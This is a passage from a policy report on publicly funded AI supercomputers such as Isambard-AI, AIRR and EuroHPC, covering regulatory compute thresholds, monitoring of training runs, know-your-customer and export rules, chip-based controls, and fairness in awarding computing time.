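The machine's advertised 21 exaflops would give a much larger answer, about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) specifies that this rating is for 8-bit numbers. The per-chip figure also closely matches Nvidia's 8-bit speed with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and is seldom used in large training runs.

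| Use of Isambard-AI | GPU-hours | Approximate FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| Rapid Access award | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10²² | 0.29% | 0.029% |
| Largest AI Open Access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 2% |
| Whole machine for 30 days | 3.9 million | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 56% | 5.6% |
| Whole AI Open Access budget | 8 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 115% | 12% |
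| Whole machine for a year | 47.7 million | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 690% | 69% |

The true figures could be somewhat higher or lower. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, though not every team can make it work well. But the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *System Specifications* gives a power limit of 660 watts for each GH200, shared between its GPU and CPU. Nvidia allows up to 1,000 watts, so this lower limit may keep demanding jobs below the listed peak.

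### Thresholds in the EU and California

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or policy places duties on a model's developer. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it considers that model just as capable.

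California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10²⁶. A US federal executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold, but the new administration rescinded it in January 2025.

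A single AIRR award falls short of both thresholds. Even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed throughout, 1.4 million GPU-hours would yield only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, one team would need all of Isambard-AI for 53 days to reach the EU threshold and for about seventeen months to reach California's. BriCS expects even use over an award, so no team should ordinarily have the whole machine for that long.

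Training runs at gigafactories could cross the thresholds. On the same assumptions, a large site with the minimum 40,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week and 10²⁶ in 72 days. If the public buyers gave one team their whole initial share, about 4,500 chips at €2 an hour, that team could cross the EU threshold in about nine weeks.

These duties fall on developers rather than operators, and they apply to only some large models. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, for example, so a university could train a very large model on public chips without having to give the Commission an evaluation, at least until it released the model for other purposes.

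### What a count of training compute misses

An operator can count only the work on its own machines. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Isambard-AI and 9 × 10²⁴ at a commercial cloud to train one model. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but each operator sees only a share that falls below it. The law applies to the total, so the company still has its duties, but nobody else may be able to tell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that programs for recognising training become less accurate when developers spread the work over several providers.

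Splitting can also happen innocently within a public programme. UKRI put no limit on how many AI Open Access applications one organisation could make, provided each had a different lead. Five of the largest awards would together supply just over 10²⁵ FLOP. UKRI could notice this fairly easily, because the AIRRPortal tracks use across projects. Alam lists adding cloud services to the portal as work in progress, which would extend this tracking to publicly funded cloud time but not to computing a company buys for itself.

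Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, takes very little compute. Training on one token (a short piece of text) takes about six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model, with about two to process the token and four for the backward pass. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP), or 290 GPU-hours. The largest Gateway award would cover more than thirty such runs.

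Yet 290 GPU-hours can be enough to give a model a new speciality or remove its developer's safeguards, because most of the model's ability came from the original training, which somebody else did on other machines. SB 53 partly addresses this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run. But an operator would see a very small job and have no reason to ask about it.

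Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and on the chips this looks like inference. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the total, but an operator who counted only the hours that looked like training could badly underestimate that total. Kimpson and colleagues' method would probably work less well too, because it relies on a steady pulse and reinforcement learning alternates between quite different activities.

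A training count excludes the use of finished models. If inference ran at 10 per cent of the chips' peak speed, 1.4 million GPU-hours would let a 70-billion-parameter model process about 3.6 trillion tokens. A team could use those tokens to check medical records or to search for weaknesses in other people's software, and the training total would be zero either way. This gap will grow in Britain, because the next big AIRR machine is designed largely for inference.

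A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay under as methods improve, since developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. The compute figure is still useful because an operator can calculate it during a run from records it already has, without knowing anything about the model.

### How closely to watch

The case for closer monitoring is stronger on a state cluster than on a private one, because the public is paying and the users have already agreed to answer questions. Proposals to put similar duties on private clouds must first create that obligation. Much of the monitoring would also add little burden. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading the built-in counters did not measurably slow a job, whereas a detailed profiling tool can add 1,200 per cent or more to its running time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that computing providers' existing data cover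 the main indicators a monitor would need.

Confidentiality is a serious objection to opening files but a weaker one to reading counters. A start-up may have little of value besides its code and data, and medical researchers may hold patient records they have promised to protect. Reading power use once a second exposes none of this. Much finer readings might, as Gargiulo and Kulp point to attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even users' text. An operator that wants to monitor training should therefore collect coarse readings and delete them when it no longer needs them. A five-year limit on logs seems long for this purpose.

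Academic freedom is harder to protect with a technical fix. The University of Bristol's *Investigation of Computer Use* (2013), an older version of its investigation policy, says that the university respects the privacy and academic freedom of staff and students. Some legitimate research will always look alarming. AI safety researchers may deliberately train a model to deceive so that they can learn to detect deception, and AI safety is one of the purposes for which the government bought Isambard-AI. If every unusual job led to an investigation, researchers might avoid work that looks suspicious.

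Bristol already requires researchers who need to store terrorist material to get written permission from an ethics committee first. The centre's director and the university's security team are then told. The same arrangement could cover projects that intend to train models with dangerous abilities. It would let honest researchers explain their work in advance and give the operator a list of declared projects to compare with the activity it sees.

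Inspecting every project would take too much expert time to be practical. Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users after its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Spending two days on each project would take 2,000 working days, or about nine experts working for a year. Inspecting only the largest projects would take much less time. UKRI could make at most sixteen awards of 500,000 GPU-hours or more from the 8 million set out in *AI open access call*. One expert could spend two full weeks on each of these in 160 working days, which is less than a year's work.

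That would still miss the 290-hour fine-tuning job. Telemetry is unlikely to catch it either, because it would look like hundreds of harmless jobs. For small projects, the operator has to rely mostly on what applicants disclose at the start and on colleagues reporting problems.

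## How state clusters compare with proposals to govern AI through compute

Users of a state cluster have agreed to let its operator ask questions and stop jobs, but companies that train models in their own data centres or on private clouds usually have not agreed to anything similar. Most proposals for compute governance try to extend similar oversight to these companies. Compute governance means using control over chips and computing capacity to observe, steer or limit AI development.

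*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument that chips are easier to govern than the other things AI development needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. A data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much power. A supplier can refuse to provide chips, whereas anyone can copy a public algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

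Governments could use compute to find out who is developing powerful AI (visibility), to direct resources towards some projects and away from others (allocation), and to stop people who break the rules (enforcement). The paper's nineteen authors, several of them then at OpenAI, disagree about which policies would be desirable, so the paper sets out options rather than a single plan.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement on a state cluster

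Sastry and colleagues treat government supercomputers, and the way NAIRR lends out computing time, as leading examples of allocating compute. They also suggest a more deliberate approach, which they call differential technological development. An allocator would speed up technologies that reduce risks, such as software that defends computer networks, so that they arrive before the technologies that create those risks.

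AIRR does a little to steer AI development through its allocation of compute, since AI safety research is among Isambard-AI's founding purposes. But UKRI judges proposals mainly on quality and fit with government priorities, and ministers want economic growth. Steering by allocation also requires the allocator to predict which projects will do good and which will do harm, and that is hard to judge from an application form.

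The operator of a state cluster has good visibility into how its own machines are used, but the largest training runs happen elsewhere. Monitoring the cluster reveals nothing about a frontier model that a company is training in a private data centre.

No AIRR award comes close to the general reporting threshold in the US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, but biology is an important exception. For models trained on biological sequences, the order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, and state clusters can host training runs of that size. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. With the chip speed and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. AI Open Access offered up to twenty times that, and engineering biology was one of its priority areas.

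Under its contract, Bristol can quickly stop a job or suspend a user, but the user can then rent chips elsewhere, and Bristol cannot recall a finished model that someone has already downloaded.

The small number of chip companies makes compute easier to regulate for only a few governments, such as those of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Britain and most EU countries are customers. They can set rules for their own clusters, but the US government can set rules for the American chips inside them.

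### Know-your-customer checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes requiring companies that rent out large amounts of compute to identify their customers, much as banks must before handling large sums.

The government would set a threshold in FLOP, initially at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and see who was approaching the threshold. Before a customer crossed it, the company would collect the names of the customer's directors and owners, check them against official registers, and ask what the compute was for.

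The provider would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had asked for inference. It would keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of funding was unknown. None of this would require the provider to read customers' code or data.

These checks would examine ownership more closely than AIRR's do, but AIRR checks everyone, including people with tiny awards. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to cover only a handful of models at first and accepted that it would miss smaller models that could help with biological or chemical weapons.

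Banking also shows how such a scheme can go wrong. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then began splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split its work between cloud companies. The cloud companies could catch this by comparing records, but US competition law may restrict what they can share.

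### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies. They would keep records, protect customers' models from theft, verify what developers told regulators, and cut off those who broke the rules. They might also refuse to run a model that lacked the necessary licence.

They argue that providers can probably recognise and measure a large training run from technical data they mostly have already. The telemetry experiments of 2026 broadly support this. But without access to code and data, a provider can't tell what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. Bristol has an advantage here because its terms let it ask users for such information.

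Many leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with cloud companies. Heim and colleagues would therefore apply the duties to internal use too, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer. They also want many countries to adopt the same rules, because developers could otherwise move their training to wherever oversight is weakest.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 export rule

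The US Department of Commerce proposed a limited version of these ideas on 29 January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The Commerce Secretary could have barred customers from certain countries or set conditions on them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The checks would not have applied to American customers.

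Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. The next administration rescinded one of them, the October 2023 order. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. The bill would be less necessary if the department were already receiving mandatory reports.

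The US government has since acted through export controls instead. It had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, narrowed this exception with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

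Under the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

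BIS defines significant compute as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. One of Isambard-AI's chips scores 15,840 (990 × 16), so about 760 of them, a seventh of the machine, would reach the limit. Those chips would perform roughly 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

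The rule can also affect state clusters in other countries, because it applies to data centres anywhere in the world and to later changes in how they use their chips. A gigafactory consortium that filled its site with Nvidia chips and later rented a thousand of them to a Chinese-owned company could therefore need American permission, even if EuroHPC had no objection.

Egan and Heim had advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds because a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, while nobody can recall exported ones, and because a ban might encourage China to develop its own suppliers. The new rule lets companies seek licences or stay below the limit, so it is not quite a ban. But it covers every company based in China, while Egan and Heim would initially have restricted only those on a US government blacklist. It also selects customers by nationality rather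 than by the safety of what they train, so it does not restrict an American company training a dangerous model.

### Licences for large training runs

Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need permission to start a training run above a certain size. A regulator would examine its safety plans, and the cloud company would check for a licence before giving it access to the chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of finished models would not be enough, because thieves can copy a model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

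The main laws on large models, in the EU, California and New York, place duties on developers but do not require permission to begin a training run. In the United States, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for exports of advanced chips and placed new controls on some models. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes most of it, Morrison Foerster reports.

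### Controls built into chips

Chip designers could also build rules into the hardware, and Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to do so. A chip could exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, so that a buyer could not link thousands of them into one large cluster. It could hold a digital licence that a regulator renewed periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence expired. Or it could block a large job until several parties, such as the developer, a regulator and an outside auditor, had each signed it cryptographically. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks, which need more than one authorised person to open them.

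Such controls would stay with the chip wherever it went, unlike a contract or export licence. They would also create a new target, since an attacker who gained control of the off switch could shut down a country's computing. The paper described this in 2024 as highly speculative and unproven. Progress since then seems limited. BIS's new rule depends on what exporters know about their customers, and the 2026 research on detecting hidden training still assumed that tamper-resistant hardware would be available.

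A state cluster could get much of the benefit of joint signatures with ordinary software. The operator could hold any job above a certain size in the queue until a second body approved it. This would stop a reckless user, but not a government or operator that wanted to break its own rules.

### Shared clusters and a "CERN for AI"

Several countries could also build and run a cluster together. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Such a project could train frontier models, work on public goods such as medical research, or concentrate on AI safety.

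Sastry and colleagues suggest that rival countries could join a joint project by raising their contributions in steps, with each country matching the others. The more a country contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of similar size. If one member raised a serious safety concern, the project could pause before its next stage. But a single organisation in control of the most advanced AI would be extraordinarily powerful, and an oppressive government might capture it. There was no agreement on how to govern such an organisation.

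EuroHPC is the closest working example in this report. Its members pool money and share machines, but EuroHPC lends the machines to many separate projects and does not bring geopolitical rivals together. Its gigafactories will also sell much of their computing time commercially. A weaker form of international supervision would leave clusters under national control and track advanced chips through a shared registry. Inspectors could use the registry to locate the chips, but not to find out what they were being used for.

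The table compares these arrangements. Only the state cluster and the US export rule are in force.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | What overseers see | Who decides | Sanction | Can developers go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State cluster, as at Isambard-AI | People and organisations that accept an award | Identity, hours and telemetry, plus code and data on request | Allocator and operator | Suspension or loss of time | Yes, if they can pay |
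| Know-your-customer checks | Cloud customers above a FLOP threshold | Identity, owners, stated purpose and total compute | Government, with providers doing the checks | Refusal or loss of access | Yes, to providers outside the scheme |
| Cloud companies as intermediaries | Large cloud customers and companies' internal use | The same, plus the type of job | Regulator, with providers applying the rules | Loss of access | Yes, to countries with weaker rules |
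| US export rule of November 2026 | Companies based in or owned from China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Ownership and amount of capacity | US government | Export penalties and restrictions | Yes, to non-American chips or several small rentals |
| Licences for training runs | All developers above a threshold | Safety plans and test results | Regulator | Refusal of permission and legal penalties | Only abroad |
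| Controls built into chips | Anyone using the modified chips | Depends on the design, perhaps only proof of compliance | Whoever holds the digital keys | Chips slow down or stop | Yes, to older or unmodified chips |
| "CERN for AI" | Projects on the shared cluster | Whatever the members agree to share | Member governments | Pause or loss of funding | Yes, unless members ban rival projects |

### Duties by contract instead of law

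A government can change the terms of its own cluster without passing a law. UKRI could add a safety duty to its next call for proposals, and every successful applicant would have to accept it. Ministers would probably need legislation to place the same duty on private clouds. A change of administration can stop even a limited rule, as happened with the American proposal of 2024.

A cluster operator's contract binds only the developers who sign it, whereas a law can also cover developers who don't seek time on a state cluster, and can fine them. The operator's strongest practical sanction is usually to withdraw computing time, which matters little to a team that has already finished training. The contract also gives the operator no direct power over someone who later downloads the model and removes its safeguards.

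Another drawback is that a funding body can add conditions to its terms with much less scrutiny than a bill would get. Sastry and colleagues recommend that compute controls come with procedural safeguards, including public consultation, whistleblower protection and internal inspectors. Parliament would at least debate such safeguards in a bill, but a funding body would have to impose them on itself.

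### Safety conditions on large awards

Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies provide large amounts of compute only to developers who meet safety conditions. A developer planning to deploy a model widely might have to submit audit results before getting access, and the provider could cut off access later if it found a violation. Regulators would set the conditions, because cloud companies earn money from the requests they approve.

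The allocator of a state cluster could make safety testing a condition of the award. Suppose a team wins a million GPU-hours to train a model on biological data. The team would describe the model's possible dangers in its application and agree on which tests to run and when. The operator would release half the hours at the start. Halfway through, the team would test a saved checkpoint and send the results to an independent reviewer, who would decide whether to release the rest. The final model would stay on the machine until it had passed the last round of tests.

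This would be a modest extension of what programmes already do. UKRI and ACCESS have released awards in stages to check that projects use their computing time well, and Bristol's terms let it stop data transfers to protect its interests. Sastry and colleagues argue that free compute should come with oversight even for universities and non-profits, since poorly supervised science funding in other fields has sometimes paid for research with unjustifiable risks.

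#### Would users leave for private clouds?

Conditions like these could drive users away. A start-up that dislikes them can rent the same kind of chip from a private company, where public bodies might not know what it is doing. A strict condition could then reduce visibility without reducing the risk.

How many users would leave depends on the cost of the condition compared with the value of the award. At an illustrative £2 per GPU-hour, the largest AI Open Access award is worth £2.8 million. Tests and paperwork costing £50,000 would be less than 2 per cent of that, so few teams would give up the award to avoid them. The largest Gateway award is worth only £20,000, so the same condition would cost more than the compute. Conditions should therefore apply only to large awards, which also fits Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small users alone.

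Delay could matter more than money. A start-up with a competitor close behind might well pay £2.8 million to avoid a two-month review, if its investors would fund it. University teams rarely have that choice. Free capacity gives the state leverage over people who cannot afford an alternative, and larger awards give it more. A winner of the EU's frontier-model competition might need 7 million GPU-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. At €2 an hour, that is worth €14 million, which few academic groups could find elsewhere.

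The weakness of this reply is that the state has the most leverage over the teams with the least money, while the most powerful models come from companies that can pay for their own compute. It would also be odd to hold a university group to stricter rules than a rich company doing the same work on a private cloud. Both points are reasons to eventually extend the rules to private clouds, not to leave public awards without rules.

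Conditions on state clusters could help with that. UKRI could use a few dozen projects to find out how long the tests take, which tests reveal real problems and how many applicants withdraw. A legislator deciding whether to impose similar duties on cloud companies would have evidence that nobody has now. Biological models above about 70,000 GPU-hours would be a good place to start, because the possible harm is serious and state clusters already offer awards of that size.

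### One government as promoter, operator and regulator

A government that enforces safety conditions on its own cluster has a conflict of interest. Cloud companies may approve too much because they want the revenue. Governments don't need the revenue, but they want successful start-ups, busy machines and good news about national AI.

Sovereign AI invests in British companies and also gives them time on Isambard-AI. If one of them were training a profitable but risky model, the state would have the power to stop the training while also being the company's investor and supplier. India's planned stake in Sarvam would create the same conflict of interest. The European Commission proposed the gigafactories and also enforces the AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk, so it could have to judge a model that its own programme had paid for.

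Export controls have mixed aims too. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it promised both to keep sensitive technology away from adversaries and to promote "the global adoption of American technology". These aims can be compatible, but officials will sometimes have to choose between them.

The usual remedy is to give the jobs to different bodies. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. On a state cluster, the capacity owner could set the budget and purposes, and the allocator could judge the quality of proposals. A separate safety body would decide whether a hazardous project could continue, and the operator would carry out its decision. A researcher who thought the decision unfair could appeal to someone who had taken no part in it.

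Research on shared resources supports some of this. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom to AI resources, including public compute. Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Those that lasted tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties that grew with the seriousness of the offence, and a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. Bristol's penalties already rise this way, from a note to the project lead to the end of access, but its monitors answer to the university and its funders.

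Making a cluster's overseers answer to its users would help with unfair suspensions and wasted chips, but less with dangerous models. Villagers who overfish a lake go hungry themselves, whereas a dangerous model could mostly harm people who have never used the cluster and have no say in its rules. The safety body should therefore answer to the public as well.

Few people can judge whether a biological model is dangerous, and separation would waste their time by dividing them between several offices. A safety body that takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for discoveries may also refuse too many projects. Sastry and colleagues raise a similar worry about giving many parties a veto over training runs. A fixed deadline for each decision would at least stop the safety body from blocking a project by doing nothing.

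A safety body can have only limited independence from the government it belongs to. If the minister who wants the next big model can also replace the body's head or cut its budget, moving oversight to another office will change little.

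## Who receives the time, and whether the division is fair

Free computing time matters most to teams that cannot pay for their own. A state cluster can accept applications from all of them and still give most of its hours to universities that already have plenty of chips. Whether that is unfair depends on the allocator's idea of fairness.

### Four meanings of fairness

Equal access means that everyone eligible can apply on the same terms. Selection by merit gives computing time to the best proposals, and priority by need gives it to people who could not do the work otherwise. A fair spread of benefits depends on which regions, industries or patients gain from the research, regardless of who ran the jobs.

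Suppose two teams each ask for the last 100,000 GPU-hours on a cluster. One, at a large university with its own chips, has the better proposal, for a model that designs battery materials. The other, at a small college with no chips, has a decent proposal for a model that spots crop disease on local farms. Both had equal access, because they filled in the same form. Allocating by merit would favour the university, while allocating by need would favour the college. Allocating by how widely the benefits spread could favour either, since better batteries might help the whole country or mainly the company that patents them.

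UKRI's Gateway route combines sorting by quality, priority for first-time users and a lottery. First-time use is only a rough measure of need, because a firm can be new to AIRR and still have a large cluster of its own.

### Users of American research computers

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 NAIRR had supported roughly 900 teams of researchers and educators, with some in every state. That is good evidence of wide reach but fairly weak evidence of an even division, since 50 teams could cover every state and the other 850 could all be in California.

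Allen and Taufer also point out that use of the national research computers remains concentrated. From 2014 to 2023, the universities with the highest research activity (R1 universities) supplied about 71 per cent of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

*Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) uses job records from the machines allocated through ACCESS and its predecessor, XSEDE. It groups everyone who had run at least one job by type of institution, using the Carnegie Classification of American universities. R1 universities, the category with the highest research activity, had 70.8 per cent of the users and 77.3 per cent of the computing time. The paper converts time on different machines into a common unit, equal to an hour on a single processor of Expanse, a supercomputer in San Diego.

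The data end in December 2023, a month before NAIRR began, so they don't cover NAIRR. Most of the work also ran on ordinary processors, although the GPU share was growing quickly. Time on NAIRR could be more or less concentrated than in these data. NSF doesn't break down its two-year count by type of institution.

The R1 universities' 71 per cent share of users is also hard to judge without knowing where the potential users are. If R1 universities employ 70 per cent of the researchers who need a supercomputer, their share is roughly proportionate. The time each user gets is more informative. Large master's universities, which do less research, had 5.3 per cent of users but only about 1 per cent of the computing time, so their average user got about a sixth as much time as the average R1 user. The number of researchers at each kind of university can't explain that gap, though smaller projects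 and heavier teaching loads might.

Individual use was even more concentrated. Between September 2022 and December 2023, about 10 per cent of users consumed about 90 per cent of the computing time. California, Illinois and New York dominate the state totals, but much of their lead disappears when White and colleagues divide by population.

#### The users missing from these figures

Many people use the machines without logging in to them, through science gateways, which are websites that run prepared programs on a supercomputer and send back the results. White and colleagues counted 35,185 gateway users over those sixteen months, about three times the 11,524 who ran jobs directly. Some people used several gateways, so the true number is uncertain. The job database records each gateway as a single user, so the concentration figures leave out almost all of these people.

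Gateway jobs used only 3 per cent of the computing time. A small share of capacity can therefore serve a great many people, which is a strong argument for gateways if the aim is equal access. Gateways are of little help to a team that wants to train its own model, because users can usually run only the programs already on offer.

### Recipients in Britain, the EU and India

The project totals for AIRR (900 from Alam and 414 from London Economics) show even less about who gets the time. Neither breaks down the hours by region, type of institution or firm size, and neither includes refused applications.

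A count of projects can hide a very uneven division of computing time. AI Open Access had about 8 million GPU-hours to award. If UKRI had made five awards of the maximum size and divided the rest into awards of the minimum size, five of the 25 projects would have received 87.5 per cent of the time. UKRI could easily show how the time was actually divided, because the AIRRPortal already tracks each project's use and can produce reports on demand.

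EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects by October 2025, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025). That averages about 62,000 node-hours a project, but the figure combines nodes with GPUs and nodes without them. The totals aren't broken down by country or between universities and firms, and they leave out failed applications.

EuroHPC JU also lists a "Final Report" under its Playground call for small firms and beginners. This is probably a form for users rather than a set of statistics, since everyone who gets time on an AI factory must submit a report at the end. Refusals from Playground would be weak evidence of merit anyway, because staff do not judge applications against each other.

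The EU has released better figures for one contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024. The Next Web (2024) reports that the contest drew 94 proposals and four companies won. They shared 8 million GPU-hours, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, and EuroHPC later gave another 800,000 to the fifth-placed company. If the four winners split their hours evenly, each received as much as 400 Playground awards. The contest may have selected well on merit, and a team training a large model needs that much time, but 89 of the 94 applicants got none from it.

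India's average of 39,000 GPU-hours per approved project does not show how much the largest projects received. The total used to calculate it may also exclude developers of foundation models, who are probably among the biggest recipients.

### Computing power and published research

Unmet demand is hard to measure because people who expect a refusal often don't apply. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. These figures don't show how much their research would improve with more GPUs.

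*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a link between GPUs and research success. The researchers used keywords to pick out 5,889 papers on foundation models from the 34,828 accepted at eight leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2024. They added 613 rejected or withdrawn papers from ICLR, the only one of the eight that releases them. They used a small OpenAI model to search each paper for the number and type of GPUs, and surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers.

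In one study, institutions whose GPUs had a higher total speed, measured in trillions of operations a second, tended to produce papers with more citations. The number of GPUs was only modestly linked to citations. Rejected ICLR papers had used less computing power on average than accepted ones, but the amounts used by the two groups overlapped almost entirely.

The data have large gaps, because only about 17 per cent of papers stated how many GPUs their authors had used. Among the 140 papers with both a published figure and a survey answer, 46 per cent of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments left out of the final version.

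Even with perfect data, a correlation could not show what extra chips would do for a particular team. A famous laboratory attracts talented students, readers and money for GPUs, and any of these could raise its citations. The sample also leaves out projects that teams never started because they lacked chips, which is the loss that state clusters are meant to prevent. Hao and colleagues' conclusion that greater GPU power "translates into a higher likelihood of publishing in top venues" is too strong, given how similar the accepted and rejected papers were.

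The median accepted paper used only four GPUs, and the median project in the survey lasted about four months. Four chips running day and night for that long would use roughly 12,000 GPU-hours, and few projects keep their chips that busy. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours might therefore cover the computing behind a typical paper. The median partly reflects scarcity, because researchers plan their projects around the chips they have. But it suggests that many small awards could support a lot of good research, though a few large ones would still be necessary for training big models from scratch.

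### Barriers for people who are eligible

#### Time and deadlines

Some researchers have much less time than others to prepare applications. A large research university may have staff who draft budgets and check the rules, and may release academics from some teaching. At a smaller institution, researchers often do all of this paperwork alone between classes. Allen and Taufer argue that funders may therefore reward the ability to apply rather than the ability to do research. They base this concern mostly on experience and call for surveys to test it.

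Short deadlines increase the advantage of applicants who are already prepared. The US Department of Energy opened its $293 million Genesis Mission call in March 2026, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Universities that already had industrial partners could start writing immediately, while others had to find partners first. AIRR's cloud pilot gave small firms one week to apply.

#### Skills and unfamiliar hardware

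A team that wins computing time still has to make its code run. AIRR has offered chips from Intel, Nvidia and AMD within three years, and software tuned for one maker's chips often needs changes to run well on another's. Isambard-AI's main processors also use the Arm design, so programs compiled for most ordinary servers won't run on them until someone rebuilds them. A group with a research software engineer can do this work in a few days, but a doctoral student working alone could lose much of a three-month award to it.

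EuroHPC JU advises applicants to test how well their program scales on the machine they want, so they need some time on a supercomputer before they can ask for more. It offers separate benchmark and development access for this, which is sensible but requires another application.

In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) warn that access will favour people who already have significant resources unless chip purchases come with lasting funding for training, workshops and support staff.

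#### Money for everything else

An award of GPU-hours does not cover salaries, so a researcher who wins computing time but no grant may have nobody to run the experiments. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. British firms on AIRR also need money of their own, because subsidy rules require them to pay for part of the project.

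Some European programmes provide cash for this. One FFplus call offered up to €300,000 per study, from a budget of about €4 million, to small firms working on generative AI that lacked the computing resources to grow, according to EXCELLERAT's *Open Calls and Funding*. CESGA's *The first FFplus open call for innovation studies was successful* reports that the programme chose 18 studies of ten months each. If it kept to its budget, the average grant was at most about €222,000, enough to pay a couple of engineers while they used the machine.

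### Countries without a large cluster

Smaller European countries can share other countries' machines. Ducznal, in *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*, counts 37 states participating in EuroHPC, and the 19 AI factories are in only 16 of them. Some of the other 21 have their own supercomputers, such as Portugal's Deucalion and Britain's Isambard-AI, but the rest have to rely on machines elsewhere.

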